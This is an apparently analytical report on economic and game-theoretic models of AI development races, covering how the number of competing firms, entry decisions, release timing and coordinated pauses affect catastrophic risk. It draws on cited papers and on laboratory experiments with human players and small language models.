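A newcomer that uses a different method adds more danger than one that copies the others, but it may also find a safer way to build AI. Suppose a fourth project joins three others, and each of the four carries an independent 5 percent risk. Total risk would rise unless the newcomer had at least a 48 percent chance of discovering, in time to matter, something that halves the risk of all four. For an eleventh project joining ten, a 16 percent chance would be enough, because the discovery would make more projects safer.

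Competition gives newcomers too little reason to try something different. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) showed that when the winner takes the whole reward, rivals choose research projects that are too similar. Each firm wants to be the one that succeeds, even though society benefits whichever firm does.

Suppose two firms each have a 50 percent chance of success. If they use the same method and succeed or fail together, they solve the problem half the time. If their methods are independent, at least one of them solves it 75 percent of the time. But each firm's chance of winning, counting a tie as half a win, rises only from 25 to 37.5 percent. A firm that pays extra to try a different method therefore splits the benefit equally with its rival.

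The number of firms also affects how many methods they try. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the duplication among them. In an AI race, less duplication could mean fewer sources of danger, but with less variety, firms could miss a safer method.

Finding a safer method helps only if the other projects use it. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the two techniques that avoid most of the shared flaws are expensive. One would build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, and the other has people break every complex task into simpler ones. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid these costs for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects would be better able to pay them.

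## Does a shared disaster keep new rivals out, and does it matter who enters?

So far this report has treated the number of contestants as fixed, but in practice each one decides whether to join. The risk of disaster deters newcomers less than one might expect, because a contestant that stays out would suffer the disaster too.

### Why the survival stake drops out

Suppose a race has an 80 percent chance of ending without disaster, whoever takes part. The prize is 100, entering costs 10, and all the contestants are equally likely to win. One of n contestants then expects

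0.8 × (B + 100/n) − 10,

while an outsider expects 0.8 × B. The survival stake, B, adds the same amount to both, so it has no effect on the decision. Entering is worthwhile as long as 80/n is at least 10, so eight contestants enter. The eighth breaks even, and a ninth would lose 1.1 on average.

Eight rivals enter whether they value survival at nothing or at a million times the prize. A higher risk of disaster reduces the number who enter, but only because a disaster would destroy the prize. If the chance of survival were 40 percent, four would enter.

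This reasoning assumes the race goes ahead anyway. If there is no danger until somebody starts, the first contestant gives up certain survival for an 80 percent chance of it. Even if it expected to have the prize to itself, it would start only if B were 350 or less. Above that, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody enters and one in which eight do. One contestant that cares little about survival can therefore start a race that seven others then join, although all seven would have preferred no race.

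### When the newcomer adds danger

The survival stake matters again if a newcomer makes a disaster more likely. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 80 percent and each contestant lowers it by 1 percentage point. With n contestants, the last to enter gains (80 − n)/n − 10 from the contest but loses B/100 because of the danger it adds. The table shows how many enter, including any that just break even.

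| Survival stake (B) | No added danger | 1 point each | 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Even then too many enter, because each newcomer considers only its own loss. If each contestant has a survival stake of 500 and adds 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster, the fifth breaks even by entering. But each of the other four loses 9, partly because disaster is more likely and partly because their chance at the prize is smaller, and every outsider with the same survival stake loses 5.

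Even a newcomer that adds no danger of its own may change how careful the others are, and a large change can still fail to keep it out. In the main version of Gan's model, a third company raises total risk from 53 to 75 percent. With a prize of 3 and a survival stake of 1, and leaving aside discounting and entry costs, an outsider expects 0.47 while two companies race. Entering raises that to 0.50, but lowers what each of the first two expects from 1.18 to 0.50.

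In Polborn's model, a third contestant can make the others more careful, so its own stake in survival encourages it to enter. In the best equilibrium of his example with a decisiveness of 30, more than a third of the newcomer's gain from entering comes from this extra safety, and the rest comes from its chance at the prize.

### Going first in a race to deploy

The same cancellation can happen after the contestants have entered, when they decide whether to deploy a dangerous system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by finance researcher David Tan, models two players who could each deploy AGI. Each compares going first with letting the other go first.

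Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the player that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. A player that deploys first expects 80 − 200 − 10, a loss of 130. If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects to lose 200. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never been built.

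The expected loss from disaster, 200, is on both sides of the comparison, so its size doesn't affect the result. With these figures, going first beats going second whenever the prize is above 12.5, but a player that goes first expects a profit only if the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost each player 10,000, the top of the range rises to 2,512.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore leads players to deploy in more cases where they expect a loss, though it doesn't make either player more eager to deploy.

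Two players who could decide together would wait until the prize was worth 512.5, because a disaster would cost them 2,000 between them.

### What the cancellation needs

The result depends most on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose between restraint and racing before the race begins. Restraint is stable in that model if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

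The example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the first player waits, and that neither player gains or loses anything if neither deploys. A player who waits then loses 200q on average, compared with 130 for going first, so a player goes first only if q is above 65 percent. If each player would lose 10,000 in a disaster, q has to be above 96.5 percent. A worse disaster therefore discourages going first unless the rival is certain to deploy.

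The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will deploy. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 30 percent with one rival, 51 percent with two and 66 percent with three. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 1,000, a player waits when facing one or two rivals but goes first when facing three. Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any number of players, but he leaves a full treatment for later work.

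A player's own conduct may also affect q. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and disputes the view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. Monitoring can also change how players behave. Tan expects a leader that can verify its rival is far from deploying to stop and work on safety. Near the end of the race, however, a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush to deploy first.

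The cancellation also requires that waiting bring no extra safety. In Tan's model, more research time makes a system safer, but the cancellation comes from comparing two deployments at the same moment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while knowledge about safety advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle. Equally advanced firms pause if they are only a little past this point and race if they are far past it. Faster progress on safety doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

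The two systems must also be equally dangerous. A player that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to go first, but a player that thinks its rival's is safer may wait. If the rival's system were 90 percent likely to be safe, the average loss from letting it go first would be only 100, and a player whose own system is 80 percent likely to be safe would hold back.

Finally, the loser must get little of the prize. If the loser received about 49 percent of the prize in the original example, the two players would wait as long as a joint decision-maker would.

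Tan sees support for his model in the fact that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But people in charge who thought the risk was small would do the same, so the speed-up doesn't show that the two countries were in the suicide region.

### When firms wait for somebody else to go first

If staying out does protect a firm, competition can produce the opposite problem. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. Private tests never reject a safe system, but they can miss a flaw.

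A firm that waits bears no loss from its rival's failure, and it learns something about its own system if the two systems are similar. But if the rival's system turns out to be safe, the rival keeps more than half the market.

Suppose the two systems share the same design, so either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A firm alone in the market earns 100 in each of two periods with a safe system, or pays 100 once for an unsafe one. Two firms releasing together split these amounts equally. Putting these numbers into the formulas that Choi and his co-authors derive gives each firm's expected profit:

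| | Early firm keeps 60% of the market | Early firm keeps 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Release early alone | 4 | 16 |
| Wait while the rival releases | 16 | 4 |
| Both release early | 10 | 10 |
| Both wait, tests catch 75% of flaws | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Both wait, tests catch 90% of flaws | 14.3 | 14.3 |

When the early firm keeps 60 percent and tests catch 75 percent of flaws, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both wait and expect 6.9, although they would expect 10 if both released early. Each wants the other to take the risk of finding out whether the design is safe.

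When the early firm keeps 90 percent, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both releasing early is also the best outcome for the two firms together if tests catch 75 percent of flaws. But if tests catch 90 percent, both release early and expect 10 when they could have waited and expected 14.3. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

Fear of missing out can produce the same result with a smaller first-mover advantage. If the early firm keeps 80 percent and tests catch 90 percent of flaws, each firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both firms prefer the one where they wait.

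### Why similar systems can hasten release

A head start is more valuable when rivals use similar technology. A firm benefits from a head start only if its own system is safe and it later has to share the market with a rival whose system is also safe. In this example, both systems are safe 16 percent of the time if their flaws are independent and 40 percent of the time if they share the same flaws.

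The effect is clearest when tests catch every flaw, so that an early release reveals nothing that waiting wouldn't. If the early firm keeps 90 percent of the market, the head start is worth 6.4 with independent systems and 16 with identical ones. A firm that releases early alongside a rival loses 10 on average in the first period. Both firms therefore wait when their systems are independent, but when the systems are identical, each releases early if it expects the other to.

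But similarity also makes a rival's release more informative, which is a reason to wait for it. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes premature release more likely when the first-mover advantage is strong, and generally makes excessive waiting more likely when that advantage is weak.

They call the waiting excessive because it lowers the firms' combined profits, but it may be good for everyone else. When the harm to society is large enough and later gains don't count for much more than earlier ones, society does best if neither firm releases early. Their model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a third would lead to more waiting or less.

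### Who bears the loss

The main difference from Tan's model is who pays for a failure. Suppose the two firms split the damage of 100 equally, whichever of them releases the unsafe system. In the case where both had waited too long, a firm that lets its rival release first now expects to lose 14, because it pays half the damage and gets little of the market. Releasing alone brings in 34, compared with 6.9 if both wait, so both firms now release early.

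If a firm expects its rival to release, the size of the shared loss no longer affects its choice, because it expects to lose the same amount from an unsafe system whether or not it releases too, as in Tan's model. If it expects its rival to wait, the size still matters, and once each firm's share of the loss is above about 130, it is again an equilibrium for both firms to wait.

A company that releases a faulty product often pays most of the cost itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, so its rivals can benefit from waiting to release their own. Waiting would not protect them from a disaster that harmed everyone, and withdrawing the system afterwards might be impossible. The incentive to wait is therefore likely to be stronger for ordinary failures than for the disasters that most concern people who model AI races.

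### Reckless and cautious newcomers

The contestants that enter may not be typical. Those that value the prize most have the most reason to pay the cost of entry, and valuing survival deters them only to the extent that they think they would add danger. A contestant that underestimates this danger is therefore more likely to enter. If the survival stake is 1,000 and each contestant adds 1 point of danger, a fourth contestant that understood its own effect would stay out, but one that believed its system was perfectly safe would enter.

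A contestant may even enter because it thinks it is safer than the others. Tan cites Elon Musk, who presented the founding of his AI company, xAI, as a correction to rivals whose systems he considered misaligned. If a newcomer is right and can take the lead from a more dangerous rival, its entry may lower total risk. But several companies can each believe they are the safest, and most of them must be wrong.

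The effect of one unusual newcomer depends on how the risks combine. In Polborn's weakest-link model, a newcomer's preferences matter only if the newcomer values victory more than every other rival does.

In his example with a decisiveness of 3, total risk in the best equilibrium is 6.7 percent when two contestants each value the prize at a tenth of survival. If a third joins that values the prize as much as survival, the risk rises to 33 percent. If the third values the prize at a hundredth of survival, the risk falls to 6.1 percent, the same as if the newcomer were only as cautious as the first two. The small improvement therefore comes from dilution, not from the newcomer's greater caution.

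The cautious newcomer makes its technology as powerful as the others', because holding back alone would make nobody safer. The first two contestants match the reckless newcomer for the same reason, although both would have preferred the level of risk before it entered.

Once one reckless contestant has entered, adding a second lowers the risk slightly in this example, from 33 to 31 percent, again through dilution. The number of contestants therefore matters much less here than whether any of them is willing to take large risks.

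If strength costs money, cautious contestants may not match the strength of the rest. Polborn expects those that value winning considerably less to choose weaker technology in that case. Their choice still wouldn't reduce the danger from the strongest contestant.

### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about cautious newcomers, finding that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances by entering. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. A private company could have a similar effect by convincingly committing to go more slowly.

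The earlier example of their model shows how this can work. Each firm has 10 units of resources, and the share it gives to speed is also the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. Here, a public project of the same size joins the race and always gives 10 percent to speed. The figures below are in percent. In the last row, a safe win by the public project gives each private firm a benefit worth a third of the prize.

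| Contestants | Private firms' share for speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Three private firms | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Two private firms and a public project that keeps the prize | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| Two private firms and a public project that shares the benefits | 21.1 | 19.0 |

If the public project replaces a third private firm, the other two become more careful, because a slow rival is less likely to beat them. If it joins two private firms and keeps the prize, they become slightly less careful, because they have one more rival. Total risk falls anyway, since the public project sometimes wins and its AGI is safer. If it instead shares the benefits, the private firms lose less when it wins, so they become more careful than they were without it.

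Caution helps here but not in Polborn's model because of two assumptions. First, only the winner's AGI can cause the disaster, so a cautious project protects everyone if it wins. In Polborn's model, the losers would still have their own dangerous technology. Second, the public project keeps to its cautious policy even when going faster would improve its chance of winning. Polborn's cautious contestant has no such commitment and copies the most reckless rival.

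Commitment alone wouldn't be enough under weakest-link risk. A public project that stayed weak would leave the strongest private technology as dangerous as before and wouldn't reduce the other contestants' incentives much. To lower the risk, the project would have to stop the others from using their technology if it won, or give them a safer method they were willing to adopt.

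## Do more rivals make it harder to slow down together?

A new rival can raise total risk even if nobody races any harder, because any agreement to slow down then has one more party to persuade, watch and respond to. Suppose a race carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and a joint pause carries none, but the pause happens only if every company accepts it. If each company is independently 90 percent likely to accept, three companies will all accept 73 percent of the time, four 66 percent and ten 35 percent. Total risk is therefore about 5 percent with three companies, 7 percent with four and 13 percent with ten.

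Each company also has to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. Three companies form three pairs that must watch each other, four form six, and ten form 45. If one company breaks the agreement, the rest have to decide whether to continue the agreement without that company.

### How far firms go when each sees the others stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a technology at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and equipment would cost too much. The stopped firm keeps earning profits from what it has built, though these shrink if its rival continues. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

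Each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does when the hazard is low, but when the hazard is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too. This is roughly what Hassabis and Amodei said about a pause.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a ceiling on how far they go, which is the level at which a firm would stop even if it were sure its rival would advance no further. Suppose two firms are level, and another month of work would raise one firm's profits by 3 percent from then on if the other stayed where it was. The firm would continue if that month carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, but not if it carried a 4 percent chance.

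Neither firm goes past this level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Going further isn't worth the danger even in the best case, where the rival stays put.

Fudenberg and Koh extend this argument to any number of firms by working backwards. The last active firm would stop at the ceiling. If two are still active, either can stop knowing that the other will follow. If three are active, one can stop knowing that the other two will follow, and so on. A larger number of firms can therefore still stop with perfect observation.

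They also prove a version for added-up risk, where every active firm adds to the hazard. The ceiling then depends on the hazard one firm creates by itself, because the last active firm would face only that hazard. Extra firms make reaching the ceiling more dangerous but don't lower it.

### How the ceiling changes with the number of firms

The ceiling may be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a prize under the logit rule with decisiveness γ, and the prize a firm competes for grows at rate β as its own technology advances. When two firms are level, a firm's profits grow at rate β + γ/2 as it advances, so the ceiling is where the hazard reaches that rate.

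The paper gives this formula only for two firms, but it is easy to extend. Each of n level firms has a share of 1/n, and advancing raises that share at a proportional rate of γ(1 − 1/n). The ceiling is therefore where the hazard reaches

β + γ(1 − 1/n).

The table is a new calculation using values from the two-firm example, where β is 0.3, γ is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Only the most advanced technology creates danger. The last column gives the probability of disaster by the time the firms reach the ceiling.

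| Firms | Hazard at the ceiling | Level of technology | Risk by then (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3.9 | 85 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 89 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 4.5 | 92 |

The second firm raises the ceiling much more than all later firms combined. However many firms join, the hazard at the ceiling stays below 1.3 and the risk below 94 percent. Firms may stop before they reach the ceiling, although with these values Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two firms reach it.

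Every new firm raises the ceiling in this example because firms have nothing to protect except their share of the prize. The same happens in the earlier models when the survival stake, B, is zero. With a large enough survival stake, an extra rival would reduce the gain from advancing. But the proof of the ceiling might then fail, because it assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing.

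The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version where the technology stays as dangerous as it was at its peak, so a firm gains less safety by stopping. With the table's values and their discount rate of 0.1, their result sets no ceiling in this version, even for two firms.

### When news travels slowly

If a rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm falls behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

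Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which the hazard is constant. If we take their unit of time to be a year, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 50 percent a year while it advances and shrink at 25 percent a year while its rival advances. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the chance of disaster in the first year of racing is 63 percent. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a firm would take at least 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped.

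The limit is long because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. A firm will stop first even if its rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing before disaster strikes. If the hazard were 0.55 a year instead of 1, the limit would fall to six years. Greater danger makes stopping easier in this example because it lowers the value of racing.

With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually, but each prefers the other to stop first, so they may go past the ceiling while they wait. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

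Fudenberg and Koh don't extend this part to more than two firms. More rivals might lengthen the delay, depending on what they respond to. Suppose a firm takes a month on average to notice that another has stopped, and the danger lasts until all have stopped. If every rival has to notice the first firm's decision for itself, the danger lasts one month on average with one rival, 1.5 months with two and 2.1 months with four. But if rivals also respond to one another, each firm that stops gives the rest another chance to notice, and the average with four rivals falls to 0.8 months. A larger group would respond more slowly if each firm waited for several others to stop before it followed.

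Hidden progress creates a similar problem when firms can restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can agree to advance no faster than knowledge about safety. Suppose that pace is half their full speed and each firm's progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly advances at full speed will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out.

The rival can threaten to race if a firm breaks the agreement. In a middle range of hazards, this threat sustains the agreement only if progress doesn't stay hidden for too long. If the hazard is too low, firms break the agreement however quickly they would be caught, and if it is high enough, they keep to it whatever the delay. The paper suggests that outside evaluators of AI systems, such as METR, could track progress on unreleased systems. Evaluators would have to inspect each additional company.

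### When a rival might never stop

Doubt about a rival's intentions can do more harm than delayed information. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop, and that its rival can't tell. A firm that stops then risks giving up its position without getting its rival to stop.

In the same example, suppose a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks its rival is less than 9 percent likely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both firms are willing. Between 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium where willing firms stop immediately and another where they race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If each firm thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to be willing, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

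Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make it easier to slow down together. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of three years before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, both stopping immediately is an equilibrium. With a delay of one year it isn't, because each firm would rather keep racing until it saw the other stop. Once the delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

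This part of the model also has only two firms, but slowing down together would probably require more trust with more rivals. As a rough illustration, suppose the 9 percent threshold applied to the chance that *all* of a firm's rivals were willing to stop. If their intentions were independent, each of two rivals would need at least a 30 percent chance of being willing. That minimum would rise to 54 percent each with four rivals and 76 percent with nine.

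### What one company's restraint achieves

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down might slow down alone and hope that they follow. In Gan's model, described earlier, level rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing rather than speeding up only if V/B is above N(N − 2). That threshold is 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 15 for five, so the more companies there are, the larger the prize has to be for rivals to follow.

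Gan sets V/B at 3, so three companies are exactly at the boundary, where rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown but respond somewhat to a larger one. The table compares one company committing to a lower share of computing power for research with a rule that holds all three to that share. Before either change, each company puts 50 percent into research and total risk is 75 percent. All figures are percentages.

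| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's research share | Total risk, one company restrained | Total risk, all restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

The first row uses the pace that the three companies would choose together. If one company adopts this pace and the others don't respond, total risk falls from 75 to 61 percent. If the others respond by partly slowing down too, it falls to 57 percent.

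With five companies, one company's restraint achieves even less. In Gan's main version, all five put as much computing power as they can into research, and total risk is 81 percent. According to a new calculation from his equations, if one of them slows to 0.06 percent, the other four stay at the limit and total risk falls only to 74 percent. This reduction is 9 percent of what a common rule would achieve, compared with 27 percent when there are three companies. The restrained company accounts for a smaller part of the danger, and its rivals still compete with one another.

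A voluntary promise by all the companies wouldn't last in this model either. At the pace they would choose together, another month's delay reduces accumulated danger by only 0.25 percentage points. With three competing companies, the reduction would have to be 8.3 points for a company to find the delay worthwhile, so any of them would gain by speeding up.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in his model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

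More work on safety could still lower risk. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, total risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the companies would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they kept the 25 percent safety share and followed a common rule on speed, total risk would be 4.1 percent.

### Cooperation in groups of different sizes

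In laboratory experiments, groups of two or three often manage to cooperate, while larger groups usually fail. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) cites a 2004 study by Huck, Normann and Oechssler of markets with two to five firms. Participants decided how much their firms would produce, and all could earn more if everyone produced less. Huck and his co-authors summed up their findings as "two are few and four are many".

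Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested 142 people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Participants played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, with new groups each time. They could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average.

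In the basic version, players earned at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These figures were the same for every group size, so a larger group didn't increase the reward for defecting alone.

Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew. When players had to choose between cooperating and defecting, they cooperated 57.2 percent of the time in pairs and 13.2 percent of the time in groups of nine, averaged over three sets of payoffs. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three. It didn't rise in larger groups, which rarely or never had everyone cooperate at once.

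Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to the greater risk of relying on more people. They compare always defecting with cooperating until somebody else defects. By their formula, the cooperative plan is better in a pair if the other player is at least 0.2 percent likely to follow it too. That threshold rises to 12 percent for each of the other players in a group of four, and to 45 percent in a group of nine. So even in groups of nine, cooperating was the better choice for anyone who thought each of the others had a 50 percent chance of following the same plan, but most players defected.

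Players cooperated much less when they could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection than when they had only those two choices. Too few were willing to raise their level first for the group to build trust through small steps. This is a reason to doubt that companies would find it easier to slow down gradually than to agree on a complete pause.

Communication may help. Boczoń and others compared groups of two, four and ten. They too found that larger groups cooperated less, but they also found that talking made it easier to coordinate.

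Larger groups don't always cooperate less. When Diederich and others asked people to contribute to a common fund in groups of 10, 40 and 100, larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and others compared groups of four and eight, and found that the larger groups contributed more when each contribution brought every member a small return, but less when the return was higher. In such games a contribution can benefit more people as the group grows, which may encourage people to give.

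A shared disaster differs from all these games in ways that could make cooperation either harder or easier. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, one defector cut a cooperating partner's earnings from 14 to 6 in a pair, but cut each other player's earnings only from 14 to 13 in a group of nine. In a shared disaster, one company that refuses to slow down could destroy everyone no matter how many others cooperate, so large groups might do even worse than in the experiment.

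However, a player in the experiment always earned more in the moment by defecting, even when everyone else cooperated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rivals have all stopped prefers to stop too once the hazard is high enough. At that point, the firms need confidence that the others will stop more than they need punishments.

Punishing a defector is also more dangerous in a race. A player who defects in response to another's defection gives up some earnings, while a company that starts racing again risks its own survival. The pairs and groups of three in the experiment became more cooperative after many games, some of which went badly, but companies may not get another chance after a disaster.

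## What happens in experiments when the number of players changes?

People in laboratory contests don't always become more careful as rivals join, although dilution has that effect in some models. When Lim and colleagues ran Tullock contests with two, four and nine players, people in groups of nine spent about as much as people in pairs.

### Spending that doesn't fall

In their experiment, 156 people in Pittsburgh each played ten rounds in groups of a single size, with new rivals every round. A player received 1,200 tokens per round and could spend any number of them competing for a prize worth 1,000. After each round, players saw how much their rivals had spent in total. The experimenters paid players for one randomly chosen round, at a dollar per 100 tokens.

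| Players | Equilibrium spending by each | Actual spending by each | Actual spending by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 2,935 |

The amount each player actually spent varied so little with group size that the differences could be due to chance. Groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize in total. Against rivals who spent that much, a player would have earned the most by spending nothing.

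Lim and colleagues attribute this partly to players making more mistakes in larger groups. When players in pairs changed their spending, 65 percent of the changes were towards the amount that would have earned the most in the previous round. In groups of nine, only 49 percent were, about what you would expect if players had chosen the direction at random. Average spending in groups of nine did fall over the ten rounds, from about 345 to 307, but the evidence for this trend is weak, and 307 is still three times the equilibrium amount.

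If contestants in a dangerous race also failed to hold back, a larger field would be riskier than the models predict. In the earlier example of added-up risk under Tullock's rule, total risk with ten contestants is 56 percent, but it would be 81 percent if each of them were as dangerous as a contestant in a race of two.

Larger groups also had more people who spent almost nothing and more who spent a great deal, which the averages don't show. This matters for weakest-link risk. All contestants are equally careful in Polborn's equilibria, but if people vary, the least careful of nine is likely to be more reckless than the less careful of two.

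There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to AI developers. Players in this experiment risked only their own tokens, and they might have been more careful if their spending could have ruined everyone. The number of rivals also never changed for any player. Lim and colleagues note that earlier experiments, whose participants had considered or played contests of several sizes, generally found lower spending in larger groups. Seeing the number change may have drawn those participants' attention to it. A company that watches a new rival enter also sees the number change, so it may respond more than the Pittsburgh players did.

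### Gambling against more rivals

Other experiments let players choose how much risk to take rather than how much to spend. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests. Taking more risk gave a player a chance of a higher score but also made failure more likely. In some contests a higher score only improved the odds of winning, and in others the highest score always won. Players were particularly inclined to take risks in eight-player contests where the highest score always won.

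To see why, suppose each player can take a guaranteed score of 50 or toss a coin for 100 or 0. The highest score wins, and ties are broken at random. If all the rivals toss the coin, a player who takes the 50 wins only when every rival gets 0. With one rival, that happens half the time, so taking the 50 is as good as tossing the coin. With seven rivals, it happens less than 1 percent of the time, while a player who also tosses the coin wins 12.5 percent of the time.

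Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found that people took significantly less risk in tournaments with fewer contestants. They also took less risk when they could no longer see what the winner of each round had chosen. When they could see this, the winner's choice strongly affected how much risk the others took in the next round.

These results suggest that having more rivals can encourage gambling, at least when a small lead decides the contest. But a failed gamble in such a contest helps the rivals, whereas in a race where everyone bears the disaster, it would ruin them too and destroy anything the gambler would have kept after losing.

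### People in a two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a many-round race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

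The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair's assigned group. Tied players faced the same risk, but a loser faced none.

Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would each expect 61 points with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent. Even so, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time both when the maximum was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, compared with 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent.

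Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no significant difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing. It was statistically significant in only one version of their analysis, where it applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe.

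Either pattern could make a larger race more dangerous. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one has just chosen Unsafe, and if there is a single leader, everyone else is behind. But people might react less to one rival among many. Every race in this experiment had two players, so it can't show whether they do.

### Language models in larger races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and extended it to three, four and five players. Only two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played the larger races, each against copies of itself. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe, as a percentage averaged over the three levels of risk. The two-player figures come from separate runs.

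| Model | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14 | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55 | 84 | 87 | 84 |

Neither model's results rise or fall steadily from three players to five. The largest change is GPT-5.4-nano's jump between two players and three, but the two-player races were not matched to the larger ones. Each combination of model, risk level and group size also had only ten races.

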